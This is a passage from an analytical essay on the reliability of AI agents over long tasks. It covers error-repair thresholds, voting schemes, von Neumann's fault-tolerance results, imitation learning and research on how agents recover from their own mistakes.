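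METR's evidence suggests that agents depend heavily on such checks. Kwa and colleagues report that without clear feedback or an easy way to verify a solution, all the models they tested often struggled to tell whether their solution was correct. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe was costly. The failures of OpenAI's o1 also suggest weak checking. In 16 of 32 failed attempts, it abandoned the task too early, a category that includes submitting a solution without checking it. GPT-4 did so in 8 of 31 failed attempts, but the difference does not mean that o1 checked its work less, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

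The researchers also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, success was about eight percentage points lower for each additional feature. But progress was not visibly slower on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. These results cover a fairly narrow range of messiness. The tasks averaged about three of the features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

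In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The newer rating is somewhat at odds with the staff's view that none of the evaluations were useful, but the ratings do show improvement.

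Failures on judgment tasks are weaker evidence about recovery than the transcripts are. A model may design a poor evaluation because it had no good idea, in which case there is no particular error to repair. As in the hidden-function tasks, the agent gets no signal that it is on the wrong track. Developers face a related problem in training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

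METR's tasks are also forgiving. Kwa and colleagues write that "very few tasks are punishing of single mistakes", apart from submitting an answer too early. They chose such tasks partly to limit the cost of timing humans, who would have failed more often on less forgiving ones. Real work can be less forgiving. Their example is chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning.

This affects how well METR's horizons apply to other work. An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs 95% of its reversible errors has a horizon of about 1,390 steps if every error is reversible, but about 710 if one error in twenty is irreversible. For an agent that repairs 99% of its reversible errors, the horizon falls from about 6,930 steps to about 1,160. Irreversible errors therefore shorten the horizon far more for an agent that is good at repairing errors than for a mediocre one, and this effect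 won't show up in tests that use only tasks where errors are easy to reverse.

### Making errors reversible

People can reduce the share of irreversible errors without changing the model. With a recent backup, the agent can restore a deleted payments table, losing only the time this takes and any payments recorded since the backup. Version control lets the agent undo a bad edit to the conversion script, but it does not protect the database's contents. Keeping the old database for a month after the migration would give the agent, or a customer with a strange bill, that long to notice the mistake.

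Tests help by exposing errors while they are still reversible, so their timing matters. Li and colleagues recommend checks along the way and before any irreversible action. One of their worked examples seems to favour a single check at the end, but it assumes that this check can correct the accumulated errors of 100 units of work as easily as those of 13. In the example, each of the 100 units is 95% reliable, and a check corrects a faulty state 99% of the time. The chance that at least one check fails is at most 3.8% with a check after every 13 units, and at most about 1% with only a final check. The assumption would be false in the migration, because the old database no longer exists by step 400.

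An agent's recovery rate depends on its environment as well as on the agent itself. Suppose the agent with a 77% recovery rate gets backups that make 99.5% of its errors reversible and better tests that let it notice 98% of those, while it still repairs 90% of the errors it notices. Its recovery rate rises to 88% and its horizon from about 300 steps to about 570, with the same model making the same errors. A rate measured on programming tasks with version control would therefore be far too high for an agent that sends invoices or transfers money, because some of those errors can't be undone.

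## When repair must outpace new errors

If an agent has a fixed chance below 100% of repairing each error, the length of task it can complete is always finite, because some errors survive and a longer task contains more of them. A threshold can appear if the agent can repair every error but each repair takes time. The agent then has to repair errors faster than it makes new ones.

Two simple models illustrate how this works. They use invented numbers and don't describe any real agent. Voting, the method behind the million-move Towers of Hanoi solution, also has a threshold.

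### Repairs that need repairs

Suppose each error costs c extra steps to repair, and the agent makes errors during repairs at the same rate e as during the rest of its work. A task of n steps produces en errors on average, which take ecn steps to repair. Those steps contain errors too, which take another (ec)²n steps, and so on. If W is the expected total number of steps, then

W = n + ecW

and therefore

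W = n / (1 − ec)

The expected total is finite only if ec is below 1. With an error rate of 2% and repairs of 30 steps, ec is 0.6. The 400-step migration then needs 240 steps of repair, 144 more to repair the mistakes in those, then about 86, and so on. The total is 1,000 steps, 2.5 times the original work. If each repair takes 50 steps, each round of repair is on average as long as the one before, and the expected total is infinite.

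| Steps per repair | ec | Expected steps for the 400-step migration |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 4,000 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 1 | infinite |

An agent with a 2% error rate per step makes one error every 50 steps on average. Errors don't accumulate if it usually finishes repairing one before it makes the next.

Some attempts succeed by luck even when ec is above 1. If repairs take 60 steps, the agent has about an 8% chance of ever finishing the 400-step migration, and its 50% horizon is about 109 steps. If repairs take 51 steps, the horizon is about 870 steps. Below 50 steps per repair, the horizon has no limit because the agent eventually clears every error, however long the task is. Repair length therefore has a threshold at 50 steps, where a small change takes the horizon from bounded to unbounded.

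An agent on the right side of the threshold can still take a long time to finish. With a budget of 2,000 steps, it would usually fail the migration if its repairs took 45 steps. Wang and colleagues recommend that tests with a fixed budget report timeouts separately from other failures, which would help show how often agents fail because repairs use up their time.

The number of steps a repair takes also depends on when the agent notices the error. At step 40 of the migration, the agent could have repaired the account codes in ten steps. By step 300 it would also have to rewrite the queries and test records that use those codes, which might take 100 steps. At an error rate of 1%, ec would rise from 0.1 to 1. An agent could therefore bring ec below the threshold by noticing its errors sooner, without making fewer of them. Its ec could also be below the threshold for short tasks and above it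 for long ones, if errors in long tasks go unnoticed for longer.

### Errors that cause errors

In practice, an old error often makes new errors more likely, but the discussion so far has counted only the time lost to it. For example, once the agent has converted the account codes to lower case, it may write several more queries that depend on the mistake. Language models also tend to make more errors when their own earlier errors are in their context, an effect called self-conditioning.

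Suppose the agent has k latent, or unnoticed, errors. At each step it makes e₀ + bk new errors on average, where e₀ is its error rate when nothing has gone wrong yet and b is the number of extra errors that each latent error causes per step. It also has a probability d of noticing and repairing each latent error at each step. The expected change in k is

e₀ + bk − dk = e₀ − (d − b)k

If d is greater than b, this change is zero when k equals e₀/(d − b), and the average number of latent errors settles there. Otherwise the number keeps growing. The following figures use e₀ = 0.01 and b = 0.05, and the agent starts with no errors:

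| Steps taken | Latent errors if d = 0.06 | If d = 0.05 | If d = 0.04 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 4 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 21,000 |

With d = 0.06, an error stays hidden for about 17 steps on average and causes about 0.83 new errors in that time, so a chain of errors tends to die out. With d = 0.04, it stays hidden for an average of 25 steps and causes 1.25 new errors, so the chain can keep growing. The spread of an infectious disease also depends on whether each case causes more than one new case on average.

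Latent errors come in clusters, so an agent can average one latent error and still often have none. If new errors and repairs happen at random at these rates, an agent with d = 0.06 is free of latent errors at least 70% of the time, however long it has been working. If success means having no latent errors at the end, its 50% horizon has no limit. With d = 0.04, the chance of being free of errors falls below one half after about 200 steps.

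The agent can repair every error in both of these models, so its success depends on how quickly it repairs them. A benchmark that records how many errors an agent repairs, but not how long the repairs take, would not distinguish d = 0.04 from d = 0.06.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar model to study how errors spread among language-model agents that work together. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives each agent a rate β at which it picks up errors from the agents it communicates with and a rate δ at which it recovers. Its measure of risk is approximately

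βρ(A) / δ

where ρ(A) is larger when the network of agents is more closely connected. For a single agent whose errors feed only on themselves, with ρ(A) set to 1, this becomes b/d, and the critical value is again 1. A fuller version of the model, fitted to experiments, reproduced both the rapid spread of errors in closely connected groups and the slower spread in decentralized ones. This is some evidence that the approach works for groups of agents, though it does not establish the values of b and d for one agent on a long task.

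Wang and colleagues say there is moderate evidence that errors make later errors more likely. They note that outside controlled experiments, part of the effect may come from task difficulty, since an agent makes more errors of every kind on a hard task. If difficulty explains most of the pattern, b is smaller than it looks and the threshold is easier to reach.

The growth in the last column of the table cannot continue in a real task, because 1,000 steps cannot contain 21,000 separate mistakes. An agent may also remove many errors at once by restoring an old version of its work. The model is more useful for showing when errors start to accumulate than for predicting how many there will be.

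### Voting on each step

A symmetry explains the voting formula that Meyerson and colleagues used, in which an answer wins once it leads by k votes. Suppose again that there are only two possible answers and that each vote is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the reversed one. The same is true of every such pair of sequences, so it is also true of the two outcomes. This gives

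P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If p is 60%, the right answer wins 98.3% of the time when winning requires a lead of ten votes, and 99.97% of the time when it requires a lead of 20. If p is 40%, those figures fall to 1.7% and 0.03%. Voting helps only if p is above 50%. Below that, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Accuracy just above one half is enough in principle, but it requires many votes per step. To reduce the error rate to one in a million, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of seven votes, which takes about nine votes per step. At 60% accuracy it needs about 175 votes per step, and at 51% about 17,300.

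Before attempting the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of single moves. They then calculated the lead that each model would need for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, and what the attempt would cost. These are some of Meyerson and colleagues' results:

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
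|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none works | – |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one running the cheaper gpt-oss-20B. By the formula, GPT-4.1 mini would make about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle if its first answer were used for every move. A lead of two would leave about five errors and a less than 1% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of three would raise that chance to about 99%.

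Each call to the model returned the next move and the new positions of the disks, which the program passed to the next call. Prompts included no history of the puzzle beyond the previous move, so earlier reasoning could not mislead the model. Answers were limited to 750 tokens. Those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Splitting the task into single moves also kept the cost down. Because the required lead grows slowly, a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. By the paper's formula, having GPT-4.1 mini produce 1,000 moves per call would multiply the cost by about six, and 10,000 moves per call would multiply it by more than two billion.

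### Mistakes that voters share

The formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because at an error rate of 0.22%, even independent errors would produce only 0.05 such moves on average. The completed puzzle is better evidence, because the system would have had only about a 5% chance of finishing without a mistake if voting had settled on a wrong answer at even one move in 350,000.

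The move that needed 18 rounds of voting shows how a shared error can arise. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, and some answers treated the bottom disk of one peg as its top disk. These answers moved disk 13 onto that peg, although the much smaller disk 2 was on top. Two answers with this same illegal move counted as different because they listed disk 13 at opposite ends, which split the vote for the mistake and made it easier for the right answer to win.

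The same kind of voting failed much sooner on another puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two equal blocks of pieces along a line by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained the full strategy. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 (168 moves).

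Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more pieces, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Average accuracy does not reveal this problem. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on one move and every other move is perfect, requiring a three-vote lead to choose an answer gives the system a 23% chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that chance to 2%.

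Pushkin and Abbé's own method looks ahead when the model's first answers to a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on those predictions. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs with 12 pieces and 76% with 13. But when all the first answers agree, the system accepts them without looking ahead, so it doesn't catch an error that the model makes every time.

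They also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves. A vote among several models might therefore correct errors that a single model repeats. The number of voters matters less than how independent they are. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that if voters' errors have a constant positive correlation, the random variation in the share of right votes never falls to zero, however many voters there are. By the paper's formula, a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduce this variation only about as much as five independent voters would. Wang and colleagues recommend counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes. In the migration, a customer's old invoice could be stronger evidence than ten more opinions from the same model.

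### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied a similar problem in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. He wanted to know whether a machine could compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. One of these parts takes three inputs that should all be the same and outputs whatever the majority of them say. Suppose that each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and that the part itself fails with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

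η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong.

If signals pass through many rounds of such voting, the result depends on whether ε is below one sixth. With ε = 1% and inputs that are wrong 10% of the time, the error rate falls to 3.7% after one round and 1.4% after two, and it settles at about 1.03%. With ε = 20%, the error rate rises from 10% to 21.7%, then 27.2%, and eventually approaches 50%, where the signal carries no information.

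The limit of one sixth applies to preserving a signal. A machine must also combine different signals, and their errors can add up. Von Neumann's first complete design therefore needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with each added stage of calculation, so 160 stages would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

His second design needed far fewer parts. It carried each signal on a bundle of wires and followed each computing stage with one that restored the signal. It worked if parts failed less than about 1.07% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctioned in 2.7% of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 did so less than twice in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would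 have made it about 1,600 times as reliable. He considered bundles this large impractical with the technology of the time.

Mathematicians later found exact limits on how often parts can fail in some kinds of circuit. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, when each part has at most two inputs and sends its output to only one other part. At or above that failure rate, no circuit of such parts can reliably compute every function, however large it is. The limit is one sixth for parts with three inputs and about 23% for parts with five.

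Wrong signals do less harm when they are spread over many possible values. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies parts that handle q symbols and, when they fail, output each wrong symbol with equal probability. As the number of inputs per part grows, the tolerable failure rate approaches (q − 1)/q, which is 90% for ten symbols. For the same reason, the correct answer can win a vote among a language model's answers even if the model's accuracy is below 50%, provided its wrong answers are all different. The paper also shows that two-input parts can tolerate failure rates up to one sixth if they have a third symbol that signals an error. Discarding overlong answers in the Hanoi experiment served a similar purpose.

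These results are a precedent for the fourth and fifth premises. Below a certain failure rate, a calculation of any length can be reliable, and von Neumann's design needs only about log(n) times as many parts for a calculation of n operations. The lead in Meyerson and colleagues' system also grows logarithmically with the number of steps. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, finds that the two systems are similar in structure because both check each small step before errors can build up. The mechanisms differ because that theory assumes checks never approve a wrong answer, whereas a vote can approve one.

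These thresholds do not carry over to agents. Voting on single moves in the Hanoi puzzle tolerates error rates up to one half because an ordinary program counts the votes and practically never miscounts. Von Neumann's majority parts can themselves fail, so they tolerate error rates only up to one sixth. If a language model judges which answer is best, it can fail too, and the tolerable error rate is lower than with a reliable vote counter.

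Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to assume that every part fails at a constant rate, regardless of what has happened before. He warned that a circuit that feeds its output back into its input can preserve a mistake indefinitely, and he shuffled the wires in each bundle to keep their errors independent. An agent that rereads its own earlier work has similar feedback. Gács (1986) pointed out that stored information also decays during a calculation unless something actively maintains it. An agent's notes do not decay this way, but they can become wrong when the database changes and nobody updates them.

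### Steps that are hard to check separately

In the Towers of Hanoi, each prompt contained all the information the voters needed. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure error rates in advance. They acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, and say they used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a long series of instructions. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own summary of the work, calls the achievement "flawless execution of a known plan".

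In the migration, the right query at step 200 depends on what the agent learned about the account codes at step 12. The voters at step 200 need to see that earlier decision, but if it was wrong, they may all accept the same mistake. Two correct scripts may also look different, so a program cannot just count identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but it would sometimes be wrong.

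Meyerson and colleagues also ran a first test on tasks that come without a plan. They had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones, using votes to choose how to split them and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. These answers, too, are easy to check. The researchers leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into steps small enough for this method.

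### The cap from fatal errors

Crossing any of the three thresholds removes the limit on task length only if the agent can repair every error. Suppose one step in 100,000 contains a fatal error, such as deleting a table that has no backup. The 50% horizon would be about 69,300 steps, as in the earlier example of a 1% error rate and 99.9% recovery. Better repair of the agent's other errors cannot raise it above that.

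Repairs bring the limit closer, because the agent can also make a fatal error during a repair. If rework multiplies the number of steps by 2.5, the agent reaches the limit of 69,300 steps in a task that would take about 27,700 without rework.

Adding fatal errors to the model in which errors cause more errors gives these 50% horizons, again with e₀ = 0.01 and b = 0.05:

| Chance of repairing each latent error per step (d) | Horizon with no fatal errors | Horizon with one fatal error per 100,000 steps |
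|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 600 |
| 0.052 | unlimited | 4,200 |
| 0.06 | unlimited | 33,500 |
| 0.10 | unlimited | 55,500 |

Without fatal errors, the horizon becomes unlimited at a value of d slightly above 0.05. At that value, the average number of latent errors still grows, and just above it the agent has a latent error more than half the time.

With fatal errors, the horizon stays finite but rises steeply near the threshold. Increasing d from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the horizon about 56 times as long, but increasing it further to 0.10 less than doubles it. This matches the weak conclusion of the argument for a threshold and also shows that the fast growth does not last. If an agent like this steadily improved its repair rate, its horizon would rise quickly and then level off near 69,300 steps. Any large increase after that would require fewer fatal errors.

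## How agents behave after their own mistakes

Errors accumulate if each one causes more than one new error before the agent repairs it. Researchers studied a version of this problem in robots and game-playing programs long before language models could act as agents, and their theory gives a reason to expect one mistake to lead to others.

### Learning only from experts

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions. It might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver who always keeps to the middle of the road. The recordings don't show how to recover when the car runs onto the grass, so after one bad turn the program is in a situation it has never seen and is likely to make more mistakes.

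Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner trained to imitate an expert can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps if it makes mistakes at a rate of ε in the situations the expert meets. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong after it. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a learner with independent errors makes 0.4 mistakes on average over 400 steps, while one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 71. Over 800 steps, the second learner makes about 250.

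Both learners have the same 67% chance of getting through 400 steps without a mistake. They differ only in what happens after the first mistake, which the formula (1−e)^n leaves out.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. After a first round of copying an expert, the program does the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it encounters with the right action. The program then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If a driving program ends up with two wheels on the grass, its training data will then include what to do there. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

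With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. But if a single action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. In the database migration, training on its own mistakes could teach an agent to repair the account codes, but not to restore an old database it had deleted without a backup.

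Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later found that plain copying is less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed whole demonstrations, whereas earlier analyses started from the learner's error rate per step. A learner that would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of runs has a 0.9^100 chance, or about one in 38,000, of matching 100 recorded runs, however many steps each run contains. Enough complete demonstrations can therefore make departures rare even on long tasks.

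By this analysis, copying alone can achieve the linear rate if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one rule throughout that can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert's choices are partly random, quadratic growth can return. The proof shows that a learner can mostly stay on the expert's path, but it guarantees nothing about how a learner behaves after leaving it. Foster and colleagues also accept that copying is probably unstable in practice, for reasons current theory doesn't capture well.

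Reinforcement learning resembles DAgger in that a language model practises in situations its own mistakes created. If the theory applies, models with more of this training should cope better with their earlier errors.

### Errors in a model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and sent it one word per turn. The model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, because the researchers supplied the dictionary and chose the words.

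The first models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward did not by itself lower accuracy. The remaining possible explanations were that the models were struggling with a longer context or that their own earlier errors were causing new ones.

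To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the models did worse than on turn 1, so length caused some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because everything else about the task stayed the same, the experiment shows that the errors caused this further drop, which is called self-conditioning.

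Even models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate when the history contained errors. With a correct history, they were almost perfect on turn 100, so greater size had largely prevented the loss of accuracy caused by length alone. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake, and that larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

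The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same however many of their earlier answers were wrong. The training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the context may also have helped. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, without that training, did not remove the effect.

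Other remedies worked less well. Prompting models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but they then ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only because the task requires nothing older than the latest total.

In the simple model in which errors cause more errors, repairing an error also ends its influence. The last remedy suggests that this is not always true of a language model. An agent can correct the account codes in a database while the faulty queries it wrote earlier remain in its context and may continue to affect its work. In the running-sum test, nothing removed errors from the history, so even a weak tendency for errors to cause errors would have made them accumulate faster and faster. The models without reasoning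 were therefore above the threshold on this task. The Qwen3 reasoning models showed no sign that errors caused more errors, but the test did not measure how quickly they would find and repair one.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models are now old, and each step was far easier than a typical step in an agent's work.

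To study more realistic tasks, the researchers read records of failed agent runs that another group had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores), but acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. A hard task can also make an agent repeat itself, so these percentages don't isolate the effect as the made-up histories did.

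### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Later work challenges the idea that reasoning solves the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two wrong solutions. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with solving the same problem from scratch, though it fell much less for the strongest models. These are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

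| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The drafts came from three open-weight models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of these problems without a draft, which may partly explain why it was so hard to mislead.

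Models that were shown a wrong draft did not regain their accuracy when told that the draft was wrong. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure more than their unaided solutions did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts improved.

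Qwen3 reasoning models appear in both studies with opposite results, probably because the kinds of error differ. A list of wrong totals contains no reasoning to follow, so a model can simply do the next addition. A draft contains a line of reasoning that looks plausible, and working out why it is wrong may lead the model to take the same approach. An agent's context contains more errors of the second kind. In the migration, the context includes both the queries with lower-case codes and the agent's explanation of why capital letters don't matter.

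Correct steps may also make later steps more accurate. When Pushkin and Abbé had models predict eight moves ahead in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 stayed highly accurate throughout if its first move was right. The pattern was weaker for o4-mini. But correct first moves are more common in easy positions, which may explain some of this pattern.

### Starting from a failed attempt

A model that isn't misled by wrong text may still struggle with files and settings that an earlier attempt has changed. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark for this from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory. Letta's researchers had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. They then had five stronger models take over each failed attempt where it had stopped.

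On average, the five models solved 26.3% of tasks from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed states. Some of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the benchmark includes only those that GPT-4o mini failed, which are probably harder than average. Comparisons within the benchmark avoid that problem. Models did best when they received only the changed files, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list. Reading the record did more harm than good here, even though knowing exactly what had gone wrong should help an agent repair it.

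The ranking of models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third from the failed states. GPT-5 solved only 20.2% from a clean start but came first from the failed states. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task afresh, though results from five models are suggestive at best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) adds that comparing two models by whether they agree on failed states does not distinguish states where both recover from states where both fail.

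Recovery-Bench also tests agents on another model's mistakes, which they may notice more readily than their own. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to an agent's own work. They studied computer-use agents, which operate software with a mouse and keyboard. They took tasks that an agent had completed, returned to a point partway through, and had a model push the work off course. The agent then had a limited number of steps to undo the damage.

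To check for success, the researchers compared the screen with the earlier point, then replayed the rest of the agent's original actions. If the screen matched and the actions still completed the task, the agent had restored everything that mattered. The replay can expose damage that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a changed settings file.

Agents that carried on with the task rarely restored the earlier state. A model that was explicitly told to restore it, and given a description of it, succeeded more than ten times as often. The test may underrate the agents that carried on, because some of them could have completed the task by another route. The instructions also included the information that something was wrong and what state to return to, so the model only had to carry out the repair. The difference suggests that these agents can often repair an error when told to, but rarely start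 to on their own. Bang and colleagues also found that poor recovery attempts could make matters worse.

### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary runs. It covers 2,518 runs by agents built on models from several companies. Of these, 1,851 were on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and 102 on BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The study counted an agent as having recovered if it went on to solve the task.

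Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of the runs that had one, close to the 31.7% recovery rate that agents achieved in GTAGym's video game. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, they never noticed it. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

The average hides a large difference between the two main kinds of task:

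| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Nearly three-quarters of the runs came from Terminal-Bench, so the overall recovery rate would be much higher with a more even mix. On SWE-bench, the agents' reasoning missed 76% of first mistakes, but failing tests often exposed the errors anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery rates to this richer feedback. That fits the evidence on self-correction, but Terminal-Bench also prints error messages, and mistakes on its tasks may be harder to recover from. The researchers describe their findings on recovery and on differences between kinds of task as directional because the samples were smaller.

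The definition of a mistake was also strict. A step counted only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Typing errors that an agent fixes in the next command mostly would not count, so the recovery rate for all errors is probably higher than 30.5%. However, the analysis of first mistakes leaves out the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single turning point.

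*ReflectPO* (2026) counted every wrong step and found even less recovery in a much smaller model. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 96% of runs on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and in 79% on a test of using software tools over several turns. It later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, and corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Another language model judged what counted as an error and a recovery. These figures are weak evidence about frontier agents, but they show how much harder it is to correct every error than to correct some of them.

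None of these rates separates errors that an agent failed to repair from errors that nobody could have repaired. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a way to separate them for coding agents. The method stops a run at successive points, applies a known correct repair at each one and reruns the tests. If the tests pass, the agent could still have recovered at that point.

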